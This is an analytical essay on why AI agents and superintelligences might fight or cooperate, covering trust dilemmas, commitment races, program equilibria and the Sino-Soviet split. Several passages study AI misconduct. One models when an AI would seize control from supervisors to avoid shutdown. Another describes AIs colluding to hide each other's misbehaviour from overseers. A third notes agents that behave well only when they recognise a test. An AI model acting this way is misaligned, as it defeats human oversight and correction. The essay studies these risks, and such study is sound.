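A third cause of war is commitment to incompatible demands, which can lead even agents that keep every promise to fight. Clifton describes agents that commit to accepting only certain settlements before they know what others have committed to. Suppose two equally strong agents can each either insist on 55 per cent of the stock or stay flexible. If both are flexible, they split it evenly. If only one insists, the other gives way and keeps 45 per cent. If both insist, they fight, and each can expect an outcome worth 40 per cent of the stock.

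An agent gains 0.05 by insisting when the other is flexible and loses 0.05 when the other also insists, so it insists if it thinks the other will probably be flexible. If both agents think this, they will fight. They fight because each is too confident that the other will be flexible, though many other conflicts are caused by distrust. With *v* at 0.5, an agent would insist only if it thought the other had less than a 25 per cent chance of insisting.

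Even if agents get better at making binding promises, the problem remains, because an agent may have to commit before it can see the other's commitments. This ability could even make things worse if agents became more willing to commit to threats. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance to try a second round of bargaining whenever their first demands clash, but they might then make incompatible demands about the second round.

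### Preferences that favour conflict

The last main cause is an agent's own preferences. A spiteful agent values harm to its rival, so the damage war does to the rival at least partly offsets its own loss. If it subtracts half of its rival's score from its own, a war that lowers each side's score by 0.1 leaves it only 0.05 worse off. If it subtracts the whole score, the two losses cancel and it gains nothing from peace. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely, but milder versions narrow the range of acceptable bargains and make the other causes more dangerous. A liking for risk does the same, as with the agent that values one enormous brain more than two of half the size.

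Training could make agents spiteful without anyone intending it. If developers keep whichever agents score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3. Biologists have described similar pressures in evolution. Clifton therefore suggests finding and removing training environments that reward spite.

### Which causes need a difference in goals

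Bargaining over shares matters only if each agent cares who controls the resources. If two agents both want as many paperclips as possible, know this about each other, and agree on how to make them, neither minds if the other becomes stronger, and incompatible demands and private information about strength are harmless. Pure coordination mistakes can still do harm, as when the simulated cars blocked an emergency vehicle even though their goals didn't clash.

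Agents with the same final goal can still have a low *v* for other reasons. Two agents that each want to rule share a goal only in words. Two that both want a healthy forest may disagree about whether fire helps it, and each may think the other would ruin the forest. Spite also gives agents different goals, even if both are equally spiteful.

Two agents that want exactly the same thing may still each assign a high probability to the other attacking if neither knows that their goals match. When agents are this uncertain about each other's goals, making the goals more alike would not make peace more likely unless the agents also found out about it.

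### Distrust as a trust dilemma

In a trust dilemma, both agents prefer peace, but each would rather strike if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does best by striking whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the trust dilemma to a race between states to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race could provoke a war or produce a system that nobody can control. Katzke and Futerman argue that rational states would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

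A small model shows how goal overlap affects which dilemma two agents face. The model and its numbers are illustrative, not a published result. Two equally strong agents can each strike or wait. If both wait, each keeps half the resources. If both strike, each has an even chance of winning. An agent that strikes while the other waits raises its chance of winning by *d*, the first-strike advantage, and lowers the other's by the same amount. Any war reduces each agent's payoff by *c*.

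With *d* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.1, an agent's expected scores are:

| Outcome for the agent | *v* = 0.25 | *v* = 0.6 | *v* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| It strikes, the other waits | 0.675 | 0.78 | 0.825 |
| Both strike | 0.525 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| It waits, the other strikes | 0.375 | 0.62 | 0.725 |

When *v* is 0.25, an agent does better by striking, whatever the other does, so two such agents are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both strike and get 0.525 each, but they would have got 0.625 each if both had waited. When *v* is 0.6 or 0.75, an agent prefers to wait if the other waits and to strike if the other strikes. With these values of *d* and *c*, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when *v* rises above 0.5.

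What an agent does in a trust dilemma depends on its distrust, *q*, the probability it gives to the other striking. If the other strikes, striking back at the same moment improves the agent's score by *d*(1 − *v*), because it removes the other's advantage. If the other waits, striking brings the same improvement but also causes a war that would not have happened, at a cost of *c*. On average, striking therefore gains *d*(1 − *v*) and loses (1 − *q*)*c*. The agent strikes when

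*q* > 1 − *d*(1 − *v*)/*c*

An agent that rates its rival's world at *v* = 0.6 strikes if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent. The threshold rises to 50 per cent when *v* is 0.75 and to 80 per cent when *v* is 0.9. An agent that sees a 30 per cent chance of attack would strike at 0.6 but wait at 0.75. More overlap makes an agent tolerate more suspicion, but even at 0.9 it strikes if it is 85 per cent sure of being attacked.

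More destructive wars also raise the threshold for striking. If *c* doubles to 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when *v* is 0.6, and from 0.5 to 0.75 when *v* is 0.75. A first-strike advantage lowers the threshold. Without that advantage, no agent in this model ever strikes, however little it values the other's world.

This helps explain how Powell can say that a range of bargains exists even when striking first brings a large advantage. Both agents still prefer many divisions to a war in which both strike. But a division must also give each agent enough to deter it from a surprise attack, which requires *d*(1 − *v*) to be no larger than *c*. When the advantage is larger than that, both agents would prefer some deals to war but can't trust each other to keep them.

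Clifton thinks rational agents would seldom get stuck attacking each other when they could see that mutual restraint was stable and better for both. Talking should help them, but a promise of peace is weak evidence in this model, because an agent that plans to strike gains if the other waits, and so would make the same promise.

Goldstein models how far a war escalates in a similar way. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Human enemies often find obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, that each side expects the other to respect. An AI may have no coastline or cities, so humans and AIs may have trouble finding such limits. Two AIs that learned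 from the same human writing might find them more easily.

### How attacks spread

Distrust is harder to contain when agents don't know what kind of rival they face. Suppose agents in a large population meet in pairs, and each knows the mix of types but not which type it has met. As before, *d* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.1. The value of *v* is 0.25 for 30 per cent of the agents, 0.6 for another 30 per cent, and 0.75 for the remaining 40 per cent.

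1. The agents with *v* at 0.25 strike whatever they expect, so everyone faces at least a 30 per cent chance of attack.
2. That is above the threshold of 0.2 for agents with *v* at 0.6, so they strike too, and the chance of attack rises to 60 per cent.
3. That is above the threshold of 0.5 for agents with *v* at 0.75, so they also strike.

Everyone attacks, although 70 per cent of the agents would have kept the peace with anyone who kept it with them. An observer who saw only the fighting might conclude that all of them were aggressive. The result depends heavily on the mix of types. If only 15 per cent of the agents had *v* at 0.25 and the rest were divided between the other two types, the second step would not happen, because 15 per cent is below the threshold of 0.2. It is also possible for only some of the agents to attack. With 30 per cent of the agents at 0.25, 15 per cent at 0.6 and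 55 per cent at 0.75, the chance of attack would reach 45 per cent, too low to make the last group strike. If the losses from war were 0.2, even the agents with *v* at 0.25 would wait as long as they expected others to.

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström published the classic model of this kind in 2004. Two players each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all types of player prefer not to if the other doesn't, but a small fraction arm whatever happens. Baliga and Sjöström showed that under some conditions this small fraction is enough to make an arms race certain. The types in their model vary continuously, so fear can spread from each type to one only slightly less nervous. In the example above, the gaps between types are wide, so it takes a larger group to spread fear from one type to the next. Baliga and Sjöström also found that exchanging unverified messages could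 make an arms race very unlikely, so talk may be more useful than it appears in the simplest trust dilemma.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more optimistic still. He argued in 1997 that states that want only security can usually recognise one another, because they can make gestures that an aggressor would lose too much by making. On his view, most wars require at least one real aggressor. The agents in the example meet once and learn nothing about each other before they choose. Those with *v* at 0.75 could keep the peace among themselves if they could first give up some weapons and those with *v* at 0.25 would not do the same.

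### A model of confrontation with humans

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI would seize control from the humans who supervise it. At every step, the AI earns a reward and faces a fixed risk that humans will shut it down permanently. It can end that risk by seizing control, but doing so carries a one-time penalty. Saklakov assumes that the seizure always succeeds.

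Suppose the AI values a reward one step later at 99 per cent of the same reward now, and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 steps of reward. Seizing control is worth 99 steps minus whatever the AI loses in doing so, so the AI seizes control if that loss is below about 49 steps. An AI that cared less about the future, or that strongly disliked harming humans, would stay under human control.

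Saklakov then lets the humans respond. If the AI would lose nothing by seizing control and both sides know it, humans have reason to shut it down first, and the AI has reason to act before they can. The paper concludes that no stable peace exists in this case, but that peace can last if the AI would lose something by seizing control.

The conclusion depends on treating the risk of shutdown as fixed. If humans trusted the AI and the risk fell to zero, the AI would lose reward by seizing control and gain nothing. If it lost ten steps of reward, the patient AI in the example would prefer to remain under control as long as the risk of shutdown was below about one in 800 per step. The AI is dangerous partly because it expects that it might be shut down, so the situation resembles a trust dilemma more than it appears from the theorem. The assumption that a takeover always succeeds also makes confrontation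 more attractive than it would be against a rival that could fight back.

Saklakov conjectures that if even one of several AIs would lose nothing by seizing power, its presence could destabilise the whole system and draw the others into conflict. The paper adds that two AIs aligned with humans might still fight each other over slight differences in their goals, but it proves neither claim. The example of spreading attacks suggests that the conjecture holds in some cases but not others. One aggressor among a hundred agents that meet in pairs gives the others little reason to strike, but an aggressor that could threaten all of them at once might give them a reason.

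### The dark forest

Distrust would be hardest to overcome between agents that can't communicate or verify each other's intentions and abilities. An example is the dark forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin in which the universe is like a forest full of armed hunters. A civilisation that finds another can't tell whether the other is peaceful, or whether it will soon become powerful enough to destroy its neighbours, so on this argument the safest course is to strike at once.

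The trust dilemma model somewhat supports this reasoning. If striking first made victory certain, *d* would be 0.5. With *c* at 0.1, any agent with *v* below 0.8 would strike regardless of what it expected the other to do, and an agent with *v* at 0.9 would strike if it thought the other would probably attack. Without communication, an agent can't learn the other's goals, so it might strike a civilisation that would have created a world it loved.

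*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026) reviews earlier models of such encounters. A 2018 paper by Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applies a two-player model of the Cold War to first contact with aliens. War is "risk-dominant" in that model, which means, roughly, that striking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to strike or wait. Dam also cites researchers who found that peace survives uncertainty about the other side's choice only if peace is risk-dominant. In the trust dilemma with *d* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.1, *v* must be above 0.75 for that to hold. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis warned that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first.

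Dam's main objection is that most of these models include only the agents that already know about each other. This is true of ten of the sixteen treatments Dam examined, a set chosen without any fixed rule. In a real forest, a shot might alert a third hunter. Similarly, no civilisation can be certain that it has found all its neighbours, and a hidden one might punish an attacker, help a peaceful civilisation, or destroy the target before the attacker's strike arrives.

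In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will attack at every later step. If no one else is there, it should strike first, because over three steps it then survives for 2.63 steps on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. If there may be hidden agents, striking is still the better choice, whatever the civilisation believes they would do, as long as it thinks the chance of one of them acting is no more than 44.5 per cent. Above that limit, some beliefs about what they would do make another course better. For a plan covering two hundred later steps, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

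Dam proves that this limit is always below one half if a hidden agent might be near enough to respond quickly, unless the civilisation has seen that every other course would destroy it. The same limit applies to arguments for keeping quiet or cooperating, so the result isn't an argument for restraint. Hidden agents can even make a strike safer. In one of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks before a much stronger enemy acts. The stronger enemy is then somewhat less likely to find the striker still there, so it uses its only attack elsewhere.

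The limit also allows for any belief about the hidden agents, including that they will punish exactly the course the civilisation chooses. A civilisation with good evidence about its neighbourhood could rule out many such beliefs and still have a sound case for striking. Dam's result therefore refutes the claim that striking first is right whoever else may be watching, but it does not settle whether striking is right for a civilisation with particular evidence.

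Two superintelligences on Earth might also not know whether a government or company had secretly built a third. Attacking a known rival would then carry a risk that the two-player models leave out. Unlike the civilisations in the novel, though, the two could communicate within a fraction of a second and ask each other for evidence that would be hard to fake.

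## Whether superintelligences could prove themselves trustworthy

A software agent might be able to let a rival inspect its mind to show that it means to keep a promise, which a human leader can't do. Clifton counts this as a reason to expect fewer wars between advanced AI systems than between humans. Such a system could copy itself and let a rival examine the copies until the rival knew which promises bound the system. This would require verifiable disclosure, which means revealing private information in a form the other side can check, and credible commitment, which means making a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe.

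The strike-or-wait model shows why agents may need to make believable promises as well as prove their intentions. When each agent values the other's world at 0.6, it prefers to wait if the other does, so proof that neither plans to attack is enough to keep the peace. When each values the other's world at 0.25, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof of peaceful intentions would invite an attack. Each would score 0.625 if both waited and 0.525 if both struck. To get the better result, each has to make a believable promise to wait if the other does.

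### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formalizes this kind of promise. Two people each give a program to a computer, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses an action. The setup relies on the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

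In the strike-or-wait game, two agents that both submit this program will both wait and score 0.625. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program strikes, and the one that changed gets at most 0.525. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". Each program's commitment to wait has to depend on what the other agent submits. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

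Tennenholtz extends the idea to other games and any number of players. The programs in his proof carry out an agreed plan and punish any player whose program differs. They can sustain any result that the players could produce by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it would if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

However, two programs that always strike are in equilibrium too, because neither agent gains by being the only one to wait. The theorem also assumes that each program reads the code that actually determines what the other does, which is much of what two armed AIs would need to prove.

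Comparing texts is also brittle. In an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding an irrelevant comment to one copy of such a program makes the original defect against it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of different CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Two superintelligences from separate developers would have different code. Each could keep a list of acceptable programs, but the list would include only programs someone had thought of in advance.

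An agent could instead run the other's program to see what it does. If both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this problem with a little randomness. His program cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. If the probability is 1 per cent and both agents use this program, the chain of simulations is about 100 programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that simulation treats programs that act the same way alike, so an extra comment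 in the code makes no difference.

### Cooperation by proof

An agent can also reason about another agent's code without running it. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that doesn't cooperate with it.

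It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each waits only if it can prove that the other will wait, so it seems that neither could begin. They do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. Löb's theorem says that if such a system can prove "if a proof of X exists, then X is true", it can also prove X. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

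1. Let X be the statement that both programs wait.
2. Suppose a proof of X exists. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other waits, and would wait itself, so X would be true.
3. Step 2 uses only facts about the two programs' code, so Peano Arithmetic can prove that if a proof of X exists, X is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove X. Both searches succeed and both programs wait.

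This cooperation depends on what the programs do, not how they are written. Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and they can even use different axioms if their systems share enough logic.

A program that seems more trusting than FairBot can do worse. Suppose a program waits unless it finds a proof that the other will strike, whereas FairBot strikes unless it finds a proof that the other will wait. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, treat the trusting program as FairBot with the labels "wait" and "strike" exchanged. In their proof system, exchanging the two labels throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since two FairBots wait, two trusting programs must strike each other.

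The same method solves a previously open problem by showing that when FairBot meets the trusting program, FairBot strikes and the trusting program waits. This is because the two must do opposite things, and FairBot never waits while its opponent strikes.

Even a provably reliable agent can be dangerous to a harmless one. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste because FairBot could defect at no risk. They prefer PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

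### Limited computation and partial transparency

FairBot as described can search through proofs of any length, which no real agent could do. But *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, explains that two copies of FairBot with the same limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have now verified results of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this doesn't make the results less reliable, because Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it.

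Duclaux and colleagues also point out that agents with limited computation may be unable to verify that another agent's search for a proof will fail. Suppose a program strikes only if it can prove that its opponent is one particular banned program. FairBot is not that program, so the search fails and the program waits. But FairBot will wait in return only if it can prove that the other program will wait, which requires proving that the other program's search fails. They show that such a proof can take more steps than the search was allowed. Whether FairBot could complete it within its own limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it couldn't, it would attack a program that was going to leave it alone. An agent may therefore find it easier to verify "I will wait if you will" than "I would strike only if I found a certain reason, and I won't find it".

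Superintelligences might also see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. They prove that if each agent can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its rival but acts however the agent likes, the agents can sustain only the outcomes they could have sustained without seeing any code, apart from equilibria in which they choose programs at random. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent from the outside has the same weakness, because an agent that can recognise a test can behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

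They also simulated populations of eight simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which programs with higher scores became more common. Each program cooperated only if its opponent was likely enough to be one it was willing to cooperate with, and its caution was the probability it required. Transparency was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removed. In one version, the programs got information about how their opponents behaved. With caution at 80 per cent, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection, while at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. With caution at 50 per cent, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponents exactly.

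These thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about a few pairings whose outcomes the unsolved problem leaves open. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs and large neural networks. If the pattern did carry over, superintelligences might come to trust each other quite suddenly as they learned more about each other.

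Duclaux and colleagues call this cooperation "collusion", because developers sometimes use AI systems to check one another and don't want them to hide one another's misbehavior. The openness that kept two superintelligences from fighting could also help them act together against humans.

### Conditional commitments and disclosure

Some good outcomes require a joint lottery, which Tennenholtz's programs can't hold. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. No fixed pair of actions gives both players more than 2, but a fair coin toss to decide who gives way gives each an average of 5.

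Kalai and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game, a suitable set of conditional commitments lets the players reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what it could secure without the other's help. The commitments are voluntary, and the players don't need a trusted third party to hold a lottery. Each can pick 0 or 1 at random, with one player winning if the numbers match and the other if they differ, so neither can change the odds alone. Since both bind themselves before they see the result, this also deals with the worry that the loser of a coin toss for the universe would refuse to hand it over.

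Badly worded conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other commitment itself, not on the resulting action. Each advertisement would then have to specify a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might publish.

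The theorem shows that good outcomes can be equilibria, but many bad ones are equilibria too, so the agents still have to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues also say that their commitment devices are mathematical constructions and may not be natural in real life.

Commitment alone may not be enough when agents have private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that conditional commitments can then achieve only "incentive compatible" results, in which no agent would gain by misrepresenting its private information. Suppose again that A has either a 50 or an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is the strong type, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stock by fighting. A weak A can claim to be strong, so any treaty that always prevents war has to give both types of A the same share on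 average. A strong A won't accept less than 70 per cent, which leaves B with at most 30 per cent. But B expects 31 per cent from going to war, so it would reject the treaty.

If A can prove how strong it is, B can offer 70 per cent to a strong A and 40 per cent to a weak one. This avoids war and leaves B with 51 per cent on average. A might still hesitate if the proof would reveal a weakness or a secret weapon. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study agents that start with private information and can reveal it on condition that the other side has bound itself to an agreement. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can avoid all waste.

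In Clifton's example, an agent reveals its military strength and secret technology only if its rival commits not to use the secret against it and to replace the war with a lottery that has the same odds as the war. Alternatively, the agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies send back only the facts needed for a bargain.

### Value handshakes

Two agents could go further and merge into a single successor that serves both their goals. In Scott Alexander's example, quoted on LessWrong, the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker replace themselves with a successor that pursues both goals "in a 60-40 mix", matching their chances of winning a war. Merging avoids the losses of a war and removes the danger that a third party would defeat the weakened winner.

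The most natural way to program the mix doesn't work. Suppose both products need the same amount of metal, and each AI's score is the share of all metal that becomes its product. The successor maximises 0.6 times the paperclip score plus 0.4 times the thumbtack score. Turning all the metal into paperclips gives 0.6, a 60–40 split gives 0.52, and turning it all into thumbtacks gives 0.4. The successor therefore makes only paperclips, and the thumbtack maker scores 0. It would have done better to fight, since even a war that lowered its expected score by 0.1 would have left it with 0.3.

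Equal weights don't help, because every mixture then gets the same total and the successor has no reason to choose one over another. The result can also depend on the units. If the successor counted items and a thumbtack took half as much metal as a paperclip, the metal for one paperclip would be worth 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.8 as two thumbtacks. The successor would then make only thumbtacks, even though the paperclip maker was stronger.

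The agents could avoid this by telling the successor to use 60 per cent of the metal for paperclips, whatever the totals. They could also hold a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of a universe of paperclips, which would give each side what it expected from war without the damage. Or the successor could maximise the paperclip score to the power 0.6 multiplied by the thumbtack score to the power 0.4. If both items take the same amount of metal to make, this is largest at a 60–40 split of paperclips to thumbtacks.

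A weighted sum works better when resources differ. Suppose one region can produce 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and another can produce 1 unit of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. If the AIs divide each region 60–40 and don't trade, they get 1.8 units of paperclips and 1.2 of thumbtacks. A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would make only paperclips in the first region and only thumbtacks in the second, giving 2 units of each, so both sides gain. The agents should decide which outcome they want before choosing weights, because their chances of winning a war don't automatically give the right weights.

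A handshake also requires a lot of trust at a single moment. Each agent has to know that the other has really shut down, kept no hidden copy and put no trap in the successor's code. There may also be no separate utility function to combine, since an AI's goals could be spread throughout a neural network. Two such AIs could train a successor together, but both would have to predict what the training would produce.

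### Obstacles to verification

An imperfect inspection can prevent a war. Suppose an agent will strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent, and it currently puts that chance at 30 per cent. An inspection always clears a peaceful rival and catches half of those planning an attack. If the rival passes, the agent's estimate falls to about 18 per cent and it waits. But a superintelligence planning an attack might prepare for the inspection. If the inspection caught only one in ten such rivals, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 28 per cent, and the agent would still strike.

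Clifton gives three reasons why advanced AI systems might fail to verify what they need to. One is that an AI could fall behind in a race by taking the time to become transparent. An opaque AI may have to design a new kind of successor that others can understand. If that is slow and difficult, a rival that spends the same time on weapons could gain a decisive lead. Both might like to become transparent together, but neither would want to risk starting alone.

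AI systems might also become able to start a destructive war before they can design successors or understand a rival's inner workings. At that stage, they might be little better than humans at proving their strength or making credible promises.

The third reason, computation, could apply even to mature superintelligences. Clifton imagines vast civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on too many details for a short summary to capture. A rival could find out only by simulating what they would do in different situations, which would take a lot of computing power, and they might change before the simulations finished.

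These obstacles are less serious if an agent can prove something useful without revealing its whole mind. For example, it could put its weapons under the control of a small, simple program that any rival could check. But the rival would also have to know that the agent had no other weapons, which it couldn't learn from reading the program.

### Commitment races

Even perfect verification wouldn't prevent wars that come from incompatible demands. In the earlier example, suppose an agent sees its rival has already committed to demanding 55 per cent of the stock. The agent does best to give way, because it keeps 45 per cent instead of the 40 it could expect from a war. Being able to show a commitment therefore makes committing first more valuable.

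This can lead to a "commitment race", in which agents bind themselves before considering all the consequences or learning what others have done. A superintelligence could think through many consequences very quickly, but so could its rival, and both might still gain by acting a little earlier. Resolving never to yield to such demands is also a commitment, and two agents that did this with different views of a fair division would end up fighting.

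Clifton mentions a possible remedy, proposed by Yudkowsky, for agents with different standards of fairness. An agent accepts a demand it considers unfair only some of the time, rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose B considers an even split fair and A insists on 55 per cent. If B accepts with a probability of 65 per cent and otherwise fights, A gets about 49.75 per cent on average, slightly less than from an even split. B gets about 43 per cent, which is better than certain war. A has a reason to ask for less, but some wars will still happen if it keeps insisting on 55 per cent.

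Better commitment can also make threats worse. Suppose A demands 20 units from B and threatens to destroy 40 of B's units, which would use up 10 of its own. If A can't bind itself, B knows that A wouldn't give up 10 units for nothing, so B refuses and nothing is lost. If A can bind itself, and half of the agents in B's position would give in, A gains 5 units on average by making the threat. But when B refuses, A carries out the threat and the two lose 50 units between them, so the average combined loss rises from zero to 25. Clifton therefore warns that making AI systems somewhat better at commitment could increase the total damage from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would solve the problems of private information and broken promises.

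Safe Pareto improvements, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer, are meant to limit this damage. The agents change how they bargain so that, whatever would have happened otherwise, nobody ends up worse off and somebody may end up better off. One version is a surrogate goal. B's designers could make B respond to a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat to destroy 40 units. A is then as likely to get its 20 units as before. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A runs a harmless simulation and B loses nothing that matters to it or its designers.

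This works only if A is willing to threaten the surrogate. A will threaten what B really values if it suspects that B would resist threats to the surrogate more firmly. B therefore has to prove that it would respond the same way to both, which requires the same abilities to disclose and commit that make serious threats possible. The scheme also gives a spiteful agent that wants B to suffer no reason to target the surrogate. Clifton suggests that while humans still supervise AI systems, they could instead teach the systems to be cautious about commitments and perhaps to avoid some kinds of reasoning about commitments altogether.

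### Superintelligences developed in isolation

The methods discussed so far assume that agents know how to use them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that present ways of building AI would produce such agents. They call an approach "solipsistic" if it assumes that the AI's actions don't affect the world, that conditions after deployment will match those in training, and that other agents are part of the background. Training on a fixed body of text and testing on fixed benchmarks both fit this description, because neither the text nor the benchmarks change as the AI improves.

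A superintelligence built in this way could excel at every task that doesn't change in response to its actions, yet do badly among agents that respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Each system does its own job perfectly, but hundreds of people can't get a table even though supposedly full restaurants have empty seats. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder an AI exploits a pattern in past data, the faster others adapt and make the pattern disappear, and that more capable systems provoke stronger reactions.

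Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence couldn't avoid this by predicting how others would adapt, because the situation after deployment would be new and past data couldn't describe it. Predictions would also change the behaviour they were about, and there would be too many possible combinations of beliefs and strategies to model. They add that even perfect predictions wouldn't make it legitimate for one system to impose its solution on an open society, where people expect to be able to challenge decisions.

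The point about new situations applies well to two superintelligences, since neither would have met an equal before. The point about predictions changing behaviour is less decisive, because two FairBots also predict each other, and Löb's theorem shows that this circularity leads them to cooperate. But FairBots can cooperate this way because they are simple programs with open code, and two superintelligences might not be. The argument about legitimacy concerns human societies and might matter little to two AIs dividing a galaxy.

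Trivedi and colleagues also use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. They count it as a failure of cooperation when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without communicating, even though the algorithms' owners all profit. Two superintelligences that divided the universe without fighting each other but left humans with nothing would fail in the same way.

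The paper's conclusion follows partly from its definitions. In the extreme case it describes, a solipsistic superintelligence can anticipate everything except how others will respond to its own deployment. An AI trained on human writing would have read a great deal about bargaining, treaties and war, and it might realise that its training had not prepared it to predict those responses. It could practise negotiating with copies of itself, but they would share its goals and habits, so this would prepare it poorly for dealing with a stranger. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AI systems against other parties that adapt to them strategically, which would give the systems at least some experience with such rivals.

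## What the record of states shows

States have centuries of experience with rivals that adapt to them, and closer goals have not reliably brought them more trust. Some governments that wanted the same kind of world have been among the most dependable allies. But China and the Soviet Union, which both wanted a communist world, were shooting at each other less than twenty years after they signed an alliance.

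### The Sino-Soviet split

The Soviet Union and China signed their treaty in 1950. Around the start of 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was still telling outsiders that there was no rift between them. In April 1960, articles marking ninety years since Lenin's birth made the disagreements public, and three months later Khrushchev recalled every Soviet expert working in China. Both countries had nuclear weapons by March 1969. That month, according to the Hoover Institution, Mao Zedong engineered a fierce conflict on the border, and skirmishes continued for more than half a year. In the fighting over one small river island, the Soviets reported 58 dead and the Chinese 29.

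*The Causes of the Sino-Soviet Split* (2023), a review of Russian and Western scholarship, found that historians still disagree about why the split happened. Lorenz Lüthi's 2008 book, the subject of *Roundtable IX 25* (Xia, Mastny and colleagues, 2008), treats ideology as the main cause. The two parties quarrelled over how to build a socialist economy, how to judge Stalin and how to deal with the West, and Mao was growing more radical while Khrushchev grew more pragmatic. If Lüthi is right, the two sides shared a long-term goal but disagreed over how to reach it.

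Several of the book's reviewers doubt that ideology was so central. Xia points to the two countries' situations. The Soviet Union had helped design the post-war order and had a lot to lose, while China was poor, shut out of the United Nations and convinced it could win an independent place only by struggle. The Soviet party had also been in power some thirty years longer and had already learned from its own economic disasters.

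Rivalry for leadership is another explanation for the Sino-Soviet split. The Diplomat's *Beijing Lost the Sino-Soviet Split, But That Didn't Matter in the End* (2016) summarises work by Danhui Li and Yafeng Xia, who argue that the differences sharpened as each party tried to lead the communist movement. The goal "my party leads" is self-referring, so sharing it brought the two parties no closer. In a talk described in the Wilson Center's *Two Suns in the Heavens*, the historian Sergey Radchenko argued that the main irritant was the Soviet leaders' unequal treatment of the Chinese, which then fuelled the clash over ideology.

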